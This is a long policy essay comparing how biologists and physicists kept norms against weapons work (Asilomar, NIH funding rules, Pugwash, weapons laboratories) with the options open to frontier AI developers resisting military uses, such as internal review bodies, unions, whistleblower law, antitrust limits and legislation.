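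About fifty years after the Manhattan Project, Teller concluded that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility and that Oppenheimer had been right that they knew too little about politics. He thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman. Wellerstein notes that the Manhattan Project put no technical effort into such a plan, although it studied many ways to make the bomb deadlier.

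## Institutions that kept the norms of biologists and physicists in place

Most of the Chicago scientists who argued over the bomb in 1945 were back in universities within a few years. Many of the students who arrived after them had probably never heard of Szilard's petition. A norm can outlast the people who first held it if some institution teaches it to newcomers or penalizes them for breaking it. The institutions that did this for biologists and physicists differed greatly in what they controlled.

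### The rules that came out of Asilomar

In 1973 molecular biologists learned how to join DNA from unrelated species and grow it in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some worried that it might spread genes from cancer viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. The following February about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume them.

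The fullest account here is Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, so he had some stake in the Asilomar meeting's reputation. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and outside regulators, which he thinks made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next morning Berg got it approved by a show of hands, with four or five people opposed, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure.

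The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, matched precautions to risk. For the safest experiments, it recommended little more than lab coats, prompt disinfection and no eating at the bench. For the riskiest, it recommended airlocks, showers and filtered air, along with bacteria too weak to grow outside the laboratory. It also recommended that scientists keep postponing a few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins.

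The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and detailed guidelines followed in 1976. Universities had to set up local committees to check experiments, and a university that ignored the rules could lose its NIH grants. *Time* magazine's *Doomsday* described two new laboratories of the most secure grade, one of them a white trailer behind barbed wire. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that the rules still apply to every institution that takes NIH money, and that private companies have followed them voluntarily.

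The threat to grants probably mattered, because researchers had broken an earlier agreement with the NIH that carried no penalty. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had hybrid viruses that he thought might be dangerous. The NIH agreed to share samples with outside researchers who signed a memorandum about precautions, and Fredrickson records that a number of them broke it. The later rules carried penalties. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval. He had to give up his post as head of his division, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding.

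### Why Asilomar left weapons out

Berg and the other organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which retells an article from *Nature*, reports that the organisers feared alarmist reactions, though they knew many participants were worried about germ warfare. Their stated reason was that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered the issue, but the treaty did not take effect until a month after the meeting. The summary statement does not mention weapons, although the newspaper describes an accompanying text that raised the subject weakly.

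According to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, some of the affable Soviet delegates were involved in their country's secret germ-weapons programme. At the end of the meeting, their spokesman told the others that the scientific community could still be united in a politically divided world.

The historian Susan Wright thinks the organisers had to exclude military questions because the meeting's purpose was to support voluntary controls that the NIH had already chosen, a view published by the campaign group Biosafety Now. Another campaign site, GMWatch, quotes David Baltimore, one of the organisers, telling an audience in 1974 that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Scientists can want both safety and independence, so this doesn't make the safety rules a sham. The narrow agenda also made agreement easier, because people who disagreed about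 military research could still agree on laboratory safety.

The NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA did not cover weapons. In 1982 two biologists, Richard Goldstein and Richard Novick, proposed adding a ban on weapons work. The NIH's advisory committee declined and pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention, as the organisers of the Asilomar conference had in 1975. The funding penalty that worked well for safety therefore never applied to biologists who did weapons work but followed the containment rules.

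### Reviewing research that others could misuse

American officials returned to the question after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001. Earlier that year, Australian researchers had reported that adding a single gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, let it kill mice that normally survive it. In response to such work, an expert panel of the National Research Council listed seven classes of experiment that it thought needed approval in advance, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a germ easier to transmit. The panel also recommended a national board, and the government created one, which later reviewed the bird flu papers.

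Miller's *US biosecurity board reviewed* quotes John Marburger, the president's science adviser, telling a conference of microbiologists about the board, "Nor can we prove that this will work." From 2015, universities themselves also had to review work with 15 listed germs and toxins or risk losing federal funds. That rule became part of the review system that successive governments have kept rewriting since the bird flu dispute.

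The guidelines that grew out of Asilomar have kept the same basic structure since 1976, although they used the same penalty. One reason may be that biologists could test their fears about escape. By 1977 they had good evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, so they could justify relaxing the rules. No experiment can show whether a terrorist or a hostile army will use a published paper, so each new administration has inherited much the same dispute, with little new evidence to settle it.

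### Codes of conduct and biologists who didn't know the treaty

Professional bodies tried to fill the gap with codes of conduct. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence institute, lists codes by the American Society for Microbiology, the Dutch academy of sciences and DIYbio, a network of amateur biologists. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention devoted their 2005 meetings to such codes. *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC* (Rappert, Chevrier and Dando) describes a German proposal to require training on the treaty before licensing people to work with dangerous microbes. The meetings' final report instead endorsed voluntary codes that would not impede discovery. That same year, 68 national academies declared that scientists should refuse research with only harmful consequences.

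A code can guide only people who know the problem exists. To find out how many scientists did, Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert visited 25 university departments, nearly all British, between October 2004 and May 2005. They ran discussions instead of sending questionnaires, because earlier interviews had suggested that many scientists wouldn't understand the questions. About 25 people attended each session. Dando and Rappert (2005) report in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* that it was extremely unusual for more than 10% of an audience to have heard of the mousepox experiment. Hardly anyone mentioned the weapons treaty, and those who did rarely understood it.

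Most participants opposed reviewing experiments or papers for security. They argued that somebody would do the work anyway, and that rules would hinder honest scientists without stopping terrorists. When Dando and Rappert pointed out that funders decide what gets done, and contrasted the funding for biodefence with the funding for tropical diseases, the conversation usually stopped.

By contrast, the audience at one of the last British seminars, mostly first-year biology students, leaned towards restricting publications, forgoing some experiments and imposing oversight. A single seminar proves little, but it raises the possibility that scientists learn their belief in inevitable progress during training. That belief would then be partly a professional norm that competes with restraint.

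Rappert and colleagues found a similar lack of awareness in other European countries, South Africa and the United States. Over 2,500 people in 13 countries eventually took part, according to a biographical note on Dando from the WFCC, an international federation of microbe collections. Dando later cited surveys in Europe and Asia suggesting that the cause was that universities seldom taught the subject. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* recounts that the treaty's members were still recommending voluntary codes and better awareness at their eighth review conference in 2016.

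*Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) provides the most recent evidence, from a survey of 127 researchers at one American university who manipulate DNA or RNA. Each answered questions about only one kind of risk, so the groups were small. About 70% of those asked about laboratory accidents had received training on them, compared with 13% of those asked about deliberate misuse. Yet 82% agreed at least slightly that considering misuse was their unofficial responsibility. Of the 24 students, postdocs and staff who answered questions about how often they considered misuse, only one did so as often as he or she expected a typical colleague to. The difference in training is what one would expect if funders enforce the norm on accidents but only recommend the one on misuse.

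The norm against germ weapons has held among biologists who can't state it, partly because few of them are ever asked to break it. No American laboratory has openly recruited for an offensive programme since 1969, and a student of yeast genetics can go through a whole career without being asked to work on such weapons. Anyone can also refuse to make anthrax for a bomb without having read a treaty, because ordinary morality forbids it.

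Ignorance matters more in doubtful cases such as the mousepox experiment, where a scientist has to recognise the danger before deciding what to do. It also matters when the employer is breaking the rule. Alibek had only a security officer's account of the treaty. A biologist who had learned about it at university, and knew colleagues abroad, would at least have had grounds to question that account. The norm among biologists is therefore probably strong where the law is clear and the state agrees with it, but nobody has good evidence that it would hold if a government changed its mind.

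### The physicists' organisations

The physicists founded organisations to continue the argument of 1945. Scientists from the bomb project's laboratories formed the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in late 1945. It campaigned to end the Army's control of atomic energy, and Congress transferred control to a civilian commission in 1946. Eugene Rabinowitch, a member of Franck's committee, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945 and edited it until he died in 1973. Neither the FAS nor the *Bulletin* could punish physicists for designing warheads, which the civilian commission continued to order.

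These institutions kept expertise available outside the government. In its April 1976 newsletter, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1976) promised to monitor gene-splicing as steadily as it had monitored the atom. It asked members to write in with ideas for controlling gene-splicing. By then many of its members were biologists. A new organisation would have needed years to find those people and learn how to get a hearing in Congress.

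Joseph Rotblat spent much of his later life on a similar project, the Pugwash conferences, and was their secretary-general until 1973. The conferences were named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from ten countries first met in July 1957. They brought together Western and Soviet researchers at a time when their governments had few informal contacts. Participants attended as individuals and kept the discussions private, so a Soviet physicist could hear an American argument without having to reject it in public.

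From the mid-1960s, American scientists argued at Pugwash meetings that missile defences would drive the other side to build more missiles. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending such systems to President Lyndon Johnson, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives these contacts considerable credit for the Soviet change. Cost, technical failure and fear of a larger American system could also explain it, and the archives don't show clearly how much each factor mattered.

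A Pugwash study group on germ weapons tried out inspections of European laboratories in the 1960s. Years of friendly meetings still did not expose Biopreparat, the secret Soviet germ weapons program. Soviet participants needed their government's permission to travel, which limited what the contacts could achieve when that government was hiding something.

The Union of Concerned Scientists began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where staff and students stopped work on 4 March 1969 to discuss the military's influence on research. It grew into an organisation with donors and permanent staff, so when President Reagan announced his missile-defence programme in 1983, it could publish a technical critique within about a year and later pay for the poll of physicists described above. The organisers of the Star Wars boycott had to build their network from nothing, and it largely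 disappeared once the issue faded.

Physicists in Argentina and Brazil used their professional societies more directly. Both countries had secretive nuclear programmes, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At a conference in Buenos Aires in April 1988, Lemarchand recalls, the two national physics societies jointly condemned work on nuclear weapons and offered technical help with inspections and parliamentary oversight of each other's plants. The two governments were already moving towards cooperation, and they set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, but the societies also gave physicists a public standard that applied equally to both countries' weapons work.

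Physics students aged 19 to 23 organised that conference. It also produced an ethical oath for scientists, which the university's science faculty was still using at graduation more than twenty years later. There is no penalty for breaking the oath, and no record of whether it changed anyone's choice of job.

### Limits on classified work at universities

The protests of 1969 also led universities to change their rules. At Stanford, students occupied a laboratory that did secret electronics research. The university gave up classified work on campus and separated from the Stanford Research Institute, a large military contractor. MIT decided in 1970 to separate from its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for submarine missiles, and did so in 1973.

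Removing secret research from university campuses took almost no work away from the military and did not slow the arms race. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory became the independent Draper Laboratory and kept designing missile guidance. MIT went on running Lincoln Laboratory, an off-campus centre for military research. The University of California managed both Los Alamos and Livermore for decades after other universities had ended secret research on their campuses.

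University limits on classified research also protected teaching and academic review. A student can't defend a secret thesis in public, and a department can't judge a candidate for tenure by papers it isn't allowed to read. Professors with no objection to weapons could support the limits for those reasons, which probably explains why the limits lasted. After the attacks of September 2001, an MIT faculty committee reviewed the university's policy and recommended keeping classified research off campus. The limits served universities' own interests, but they did not stop the weapons work itself.

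### The weapons laboratories as a rival profession

Los Alamos and Livermore sustained their own professional norm. Its main rule is that a competent physicist helps keep the country's nuclear weapons safe and reliable, and leaves their use to elected leaders. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who began fieldwork at Livermore in the late 1980s, met Christians, Democrats and opponents of the Vietnam War among the weapons designers. Most had thought about the ethics of their work and believed the bombs existed to prevent a war. Many thought it irresponsible to leave such work to less careful people.

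The laboratories were good at passing this norm on. They recruited through summer jobs and fellowships, paid better than universities, and freed physicists from writing grant applications. A young designer proved herself to her elders by working on a nuclear test. Because her best work was secret, only colleagues who already shared the norm could appreciate it. Physicists could spend a whole career at Los Alamos, which now employs more than 15,000 people, while FAS and Pugwash relied on their members' spare time.

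A strong norm of loyalty can conflict with honesty. In 1985 Roy Woodruff resigned as head of Livermore's weapons programme because the laboratory's director would not let him correct Edward Teller's optimistic claims to officials about an X-ray laser for missile defence. Woodruff ended up in a lesser job before investigators supported his complaint. He had no objection to building weapons, but he was defending the rule that a designer tells the client the truth, while the laboratory protected its budget and its most famous founder.

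Fort Detrick had a similar culture. According to Vogel, its scientists' motives ranged from patriotism to the generous funding, and they accepted limits on publishing in return. Vogel counts its safety technology, including sealed cabinets for handling germs, among its main legacies to open science. But its culture of weapons research didn't survive the end of the weapons programme. Two years after ending the programme, Nixon handed part of the site to cancer researchers. No comparable decision closed Los Alamos, and its staff still had well-paid work on the existing warheads after nuclear testing ended in 1992.

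### What mattered most

| Institution | What it controlled | Penalty | When tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH safety rules and local committees | Research grants | Loss of funding | Unapproved patient experiment, 1980 | The scientist lost his post and grants; the rules remain |
| Dual-use review | Federal funding for listed experiments | Loss of funding | Bird flu, 2011; changes of government | Repeated rewriting |
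| Codes of conduct | Very little | Colleagues' disapproval | Seminars from 2004 | Few scientists knew the issue |
| Scientists' organisations | Expertise, publicity, foreign contacts | Public embarrassment | Missile defence, 1960s and 1980s | Some probable influence on policy |
| University limits on secrecy | Campus laboratories, degrees, tenure | Refusal of the contract | After September 2001 | The limits held; the weapons work had moved elsewhere |
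| Weapons laboratories | Jobs, equipment, security clearances | Loss of clearance, status or post | End of testing, 1992 | The profession survived |

Funding seems to have mattered most, especially when it supported whole careers. The United States stopped funding offensive biological weapons in 1969, and its scientists stopped making them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but continued to fund its weapons program, which produced the weapons it wanted. The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA lasted without a special statute because most academic biologists needed its grants.

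Law makes a decision hard to reverse. Nixon's order came three years before the treaty, and Congress did not make germ-weapons work a crime for individuals until 1990. Since then, a president who wanted to restart the programme would have had to abandon a treaty and get a criminal law repealed. That protection can weaken. An April 2026 workshop held by CGSR (2026), a policy centre at Livermore, said that two years earlier the treaty had "looked central" to strengthening the norm.

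Gatekeepers, such as editors and safety committees, rank third. They worked well when they had a concrete question to answer, such as whether a paper dealt with fission or a laboratory had the right safety cabinets, and badly when they had to predict misuse. Standing organisations rarely stopped any work themselves, but over several decades they may have done more than gatekeepers by supplying the arguments and personal contacts that treaties needed. Training ranks last, mainly because few scientists received any.

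Historians would dispute parts of this order. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall regard Asilomar as proof that scientists can act responsibly, which would give more credit to professional conviction and less to NIH funding. Wright's account suggests that the funding agency had settled on the approach before the meeting. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the meeting's real legacy as the model of scientists governing themselves rather than any rule written there. Vogel considers dissenting microbiologists integral to the end of the germ-weapons programme, which would mean that scientists helped to stop its funding.

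## What model developers can and cannot copy

The NIH could make biologists follow its safety rules because most academic biologists needed its grants. No public agency has similar leverage over the frontier labs, which get their money from investors and commercial customers. The Department of Defense has used its buying power to remove limits on military use. Developers who want a lasting norm therefore can't copy the strongest institution the biologists had, and the weaker ones may work differently in AI.

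### Six conditions

| Condition | Nuclear physics | Biology after 1969 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of capable actors | A handful of laboratories in 1939; nine armed states now | Thousands of laboratories | A few leading labs, with downloadable models some months behind |
| Visibility of the forbidden object | High: enrichment plants, test explosions | Partial: purpose and quantity | Low: the same weights do permitted and forbidden work |
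| Who employs the expert | The state, its contractors and universities | Universities, hospitals, drug companies | Private companies that pay partly in shares |
| Who pays for the work | Mostly the state | Largely health agencies | Investors and commercial customers |
| Who can detect a breach | Inspectors, satellites, earthquake monitors | Colleagues and safety committees, except in secret programmes | The military user, and the developer only if it sees the requests |
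| How much the state wants the capability | Very much | Hardly at all, in the American case | Very much |

Five chief executives can agree on a rule more easily than thousands of biologists can, but seven companies already supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Even if all seven refused, the department could download a slightly older model without anyone's permission. The labs could at most keep their best models out of a military use for some months.

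AI compares worst on detecting breaches, and colleagues can't disapprove of a breach they don't know about. Earthquake monitors in one country can pick up a nuclear test in another. But according to Alex Turner, the former DeepMind researcher, Anthropic's chief executive still doesn't know what part, if any, the company's model Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

Employment looks more promising. AI researchers are scarce, so a rival will usually hire one who resigns, whereas a Soviet microbiologist had nowhere else to work. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that as civilian AI becomes useful in war, governments may restrict where researchers can go and what they can publish. Physicists with clearances have faced such restrictions since the 1940s.

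The companies that sell computing power come closest to the NIH's position. One commenter on Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) thought that Anthropic would soon have had to close if Amazon and Google had stopped selling to it after the Pentagon designated it a risk. Both kept selling to it. In principle they could sell only to labs that meet conditions on their conduct, as the NIH did with its grants, but both also sell cloud services to the military.

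AI resembles nuclear weapons on the last condition. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth promising "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Turner notes that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request sought more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marines. A norm among AI developers would have to survive under a government that dislikes it, which the biologists' norm in America never had to do.

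### A review body inside the company

Since the 1970s, local committees have checked DNA experiments before they start. Turner designed something similar for an AI company while he was still at DeepMind, and published it after he left as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026). He proposed writing two limits into contracts and having a committee check that contracts comply with them.

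The first limit bars the company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets unless a person controls each attack. That person must form an independent judgment, so a system that produces recommendations too fast for anyone to weigh them does not qualify. A colonel who spends forty-five seconds on each building would probably not meet this requirement. Defences against incoming missiles are exempt.

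The second limit bars the company's AI from using bulk data to profile individuals unless investigators already had specific grounds to look at them. Inside the United States, investigators would also need a judge's approval. The limit covers data bought from brokers and applies whatever an agency calls its search, which closes the gap that Brad Carson, the former Army lawyer, found in OpenAI's contract.

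The chief scientist would appoint a review body of seven senior employees. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers, and one from another field, such as the law of war. The body would have ten business days to examine any contract that might touch either limit before the company signed it, and could take ten more. If it issued no finding by then, the company could sign.

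The body could not block a contract. If it found a breach, the chief scientist or chief executive could still go ahead after explaining the decision to its members in writing. Once a year the company would tell all its AI staff how often either had done so. The company could abolish the body only after giving staff thirty days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

Turner also dealt with some problems that had weakened earlier advisers. Two or three members would hold security clearances and give the others an unclassified summary of their judgment, which eases Lederberg's worry about experts who can't consult colleagues. A member who resigned over a disagreement could tell the staff why, which Rotblat could not do. An employee could ask about the status of a deployment she was assigned to, and if managers had overruled the body on it, they couldn't make her continue. This right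 to abstain is workable because it applies to a particular project, but it would not help someone whose job is to improve the general model.

The Pentagon could defeat the scheme by refusing the terms, and Turner concedes that it would have refused them. To enforce the limits, the company would have to monitor any use near targeting or profiling and be able to suspend the service within 72 hours. On networks cut off from the outside, the company would supply only models built for a single task, such as translation, with other abilities removed as far as possible, but the Pentagon wants general-purpose models on its classified networks. Under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a supplier's power to cut off service also helps make the supplier a supply-chain risk.

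Officials could also silence the cleared members by claiming that their summaries were secret. Turner replies that an employee's opinion of the company's own product doesn't belong to the government. He may be right, but the member would risk prosecution while lawyers argued the point. His proposal sensibly lets her stay quiet if an outside lawyer confirms the risk.

The system is weak within the company because the only regular penalty is a number in an internal report. A chief executive who doesn't mind reporting four overrides a year to his staff can keep overriding decisions. Turner gave managers another reason to care, citing *Al Shimari v. CACI*, in which a federal appeals court this year upheld a $42 million verdict against a contractor over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. No court has yet held an AI supplier similarly liable. If one did, fear of lawsuits might build support for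 review bodies, as it did for safety rules at Asilomar.

Turner suggested that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, head the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner writes in Transformer that the senior policy staff never answered him, though they passed the proposal to relatively junior colleagues for a first review. Those reviewers seemed keen but told him an answer would take months. Google signed its deal the same month.

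Readers of Turner's essay disagreed about whether his campaign had been governance. One called it a petition and concluded that people should work toward enforceable laws. Another replied that the proposed policies would have enforced principles DeepMind already professed. The first reader seems closer to the truth, because the NIH's committees were backed by a funder, while Turner's would have had only management's goodwill.

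Another reader credited Anthropic's refusal to its structure, which gives independent trustees a say over the company, and someone else answered that lawyers can always get around such arrangements. One refusal can't settle the disagreement, especially since the chief executive who made it also founded the company. A review body will have proved effective when a company gives up a lucrative contract because of an adverse finding, and does so again under a different chief executive. A year in which the company never overrode the body would prove little, since the body might have approved everything.

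### Professional societies

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of about 100,000 computer scientists and engineers, rewrote its code of ethics in 2018. The code requires members to avoid harm and to make sure that any harm they intend is ethically justified. An engineer who builds targeting software can satisfy this if she thinks the war is just. The code of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' society, puts the safety, health and welfare of the public first, which is just as open to interpretation.

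Both societies can expel members. But an engineer whom the ACM expels loses access to some journals and conference discounts and can keep working, unlike a doctor who loses her licence. AI labs don't ask job applicants whether they are members. Computing conferences have more power, since they can reject papers, and some already review submissions for ethical problems. Gregory Breit's committee relied on the same power over physicists in 1940. Rejecting papers would achieve little here because a lab can sell a model to an army without publishing anything about it.

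A newer society, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, had an opportunity to act in February 2026, when it was meeting in Paris two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic ran out. The association dates from 2024 and had 136 affiliated organisations, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). Its president, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for about a decade.

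Turner, who was there, says Russell agreed to seek a statement. At the closing session Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, asked for a show of hands, and almost everyone supported a statement backing Anthropic's right to do business. Nitzberg told Turner that a poll of members would close the next night. Russell would sign for the association if two-thirds agreed, and in his own name otherwise. Turner paid $75 to join so he could vote. The poll never opened, and no statement followed.

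Turner is also the main source for the association's side. Nitzberg first told him that the association would have to act after the deadline, and later that it had no need to act because Anthropic had already declared it would not give way. Turner accepts that Russell had promised a statement only if time permitted. A young association with affiliates in more than a hundred countries may also have had good reason not to confront the American government within two days. But Anthropic's lawsuits went on for months, and Russell, who had called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" on stage, had time to say so in writing.

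Other groups moved faster. On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, wrote to the Pentagon to express concern, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). The next day the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) announced a letter to the armed services committees of Congress from figures in business, technology and national security. The trade group had permanent staff and members with money at stake. Its letter defended a supplier against punishment and did not name Anthropic, so it did not support a norm about weapons.

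A professional society could prepare for the next dispute by deciding in advance who may speak for it and how quickly members must vote. It would show that it matters if it criticised a named lab that employs many of its members and kept those members. That would be hard. In 1968 the microbiologists' society could agree to leave Fort Detrick only by avoiding the ethical question.

### Unions

DeepMind's UK staff are trying to get a contract that their employer has to honour, which professional societies can't offer. In a vote limited to staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU), 98% backed the bid for recognition, according to Computer Weekly. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". After months of talks, the two unions seeking recognition applied to the Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November for a ballot of about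 1,000 staff. The CWU's John Chadfield says management treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google says it acted in good faith (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)).

Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, treats the ballot as certain and puts the number of staff at 1,200. The unions would win if more people voted yes than no, and organisers hope that over half will vote. Google argues that it only has to discuss pay, hours and holiday, which would keep the staff's proposed right to refuse projects out of the talks.

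A strike over military contracts would also be legally risky. British law protects strikers only in a dispute that is mainly about issues like pay, duties and working conditions. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), the Court of Appeal stopped broadcasting staff from blocking transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have had a lawful dispute if it had first demanded a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. The DeepMind unions' demand for a right to refuse closely resembles that demand. But the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later warned that unions can't turn a political dispute into an employment one just by asking for a new contract term.

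Organising has at least become easier. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change in the law* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will admit recruiters from another union, Prospect, to offices including its London site at King's Cross. A recruiter in the canteen can find supporters more easily than Turner could by counting hearts on a message.

Staff have already won one concession without union recognition. Sofia Liguori published the clause that barred her for life from criticising DeepMind, and Steinhorn says her public campaign led the company to start looking at amending existing contracts. Organisers worry that automation will soon make them replaceable too, which is a reason to settle terms now.

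American staff are further behind. Google employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, and it has negotiated agreements for some of Google's contractors, but Alphabet doesn't recognise it for bargaining, according to traeai. American employers have to bargain only over pay, hours and working conditions, and the choice of customers is normally up to the company. The main test of a union will be whether an engineer can use a refusal clause and still get promoted.

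### Whistleblower protection

Federal law protects employees of American defence contractors who report lawbreaking, gross waste, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety connected with a contract. The protection covers reports to Congress, an inspector general, certain other officials, a court, or someone at the company responsible for investigating misconduct, but not leaks to newspapers.

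In 2025, California added protection for safety staff at frontier labs who report catastrophic dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the protection is weakest for the uses that trouble DeepMind's staff. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a broader federal bill for AI employees, which Congress has not passed.

These laws protect people who report that somebody broke a rule. An engineer who learns that the army is using her model to rank targets, under a contract that allows any lawful use, has no breach to report. Each limit a company gives up in negotiations therefore reduces what its staff can safely disclose. Biologists are better placed, because an employee who reports a germ weapon is reporting a crime. British law has the same gap. It overrides a contract that would stop a worker from reporting a crime or a danger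 to safety in the proper way, but it doesn't protect a worker who objects to a lawful sale.

Good whistleblower protection should produce cases in which an inspector general confirms an employee's report, the department changes its conduct, and the employee keeps her clearance. Some of those cases would be secret, but inspectors could publish how many there are.

### Agreements between rival labs

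Physicists could agree to withhold papers in 1940, and biologists to postpone experiments in 1974, because they weren't competing for customers as the frontier labs are. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on the terms on which they will sell, and a good motive is not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

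That rule protected the engineers' fees. A joint refusal to supply autonomous weapons would cost the labs money, so a court might well treat it more leniently. Few company lawyers would want to test this, because customers who win such cases collect triple damages. The federal government can also both prosecute and sue as an injured customer, and the Justice Department would be deciding whether to act just after the labs had refused the Pentagon.

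Developers can be sued even for what their leaders say in public. In July 2026 researchers published an open letter about the pace of AI development, one of several such appeals that month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement. The claim looks weak if it rests only on public statements, since rivals may hold the same opinion without having agreed to anything. But it gives every legal department a reason to keep its chief executive from discussing common limits with a competitor. In February OpenAI already believed that the law barred it from discussing the Pentagon with Anthropic.

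Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance might cover exchanging test results, but this administration seems very unlikely to issue guidance on how companies could jointly refuse its contracts.

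Without a waiver, labs can still jointly ask Congress for a law, since antitrust law doesn't punish petitioning the government. Each can also publish its red lines and let the others copy them. OpenAI asked the department to offer every lab the same terms, which was safer than a pact because the customer would have set them.

*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes his proposal for an American standards body for frontier labs, modelled on FINRA. FINRA writes rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal regulator, and can bar a person from the trade. A body with that power over AI developers could bar them from the field, which the ACM cannot do, and government approval of its rules would ease the antitrust problem. But Hassabis wants the body to set tests for AI risks and to sit within the government, so it is unlikely to discipline an engineer for helping the Pentagon.

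If two labs separately refused the same clause and neither gave way when a third accepted it, the public could tell that a common norm existed, but in 2026 only Anthropic refused.

### Legislation

A law would bind the military whichever lab supplied it, so no lab would lose a sale to a less scrupulous rival. It would also answer the Pentagon's complaint that unelected executives are setting the limits.

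Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The defence act passed in 2023 requires the department to notify Congress when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, and the next year's act requires periodic reports until 2029 on the weapons the department approves. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would limit autonomous killing, domestic surveillance with AI, and any use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. It has not become law. The Senate committee's defence bill would partly achieve her bill's aims on weapons, if the House accepts it.

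Congress has come closer to passing the limit on surveillance, and it did so before any lab had refused a contract over it. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. The House majority came from both parties, which suggests developers would find more allies in Congress on purchased data than on autonomous weapons.

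The annual defence bill is the most likely way to enact either limit, because Congress passes one every year and can add a clause to it. But the next year's bill can repeal that clause. A clause addressed to the department also gives an individual engineer less to rely on than the germ-weapons statute gives a biologist, because an engineer who helps break the clause commits no offence. She could, however, report a breach and claim protection as a whistleblower.

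Developers can contribute to the rules much as the atomic scientists did through their federation after 1945. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that AI experts from several fields need to take part directly in writing them. A legislator may not realise that a limit on "fully autonomous" weapons would miss software that ranks targets faster than an officer can read. Turner planned for law to replace his proposed company limits, which would lapse only if the chief scientist and five of the seven reviewers agreed that a new law was at least as strict.

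International talks now cover more of military AI, but they have not produced firmer commitments. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that governments have given more attention to military AI in general since 2023, including at a series of summits on its responsible use. The third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026. Hiebert thinks that middle-sized powers must press for responsible use as the strongest militaries lose interest. They could at least pass laws for their own armed forces and companies.

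An American statute would have proved effective and durable if the department cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of it, and Congress then kept the clause after control of either chamber changed. Annual reports of full compliance would not be proof if no outsider could check the classified systems.
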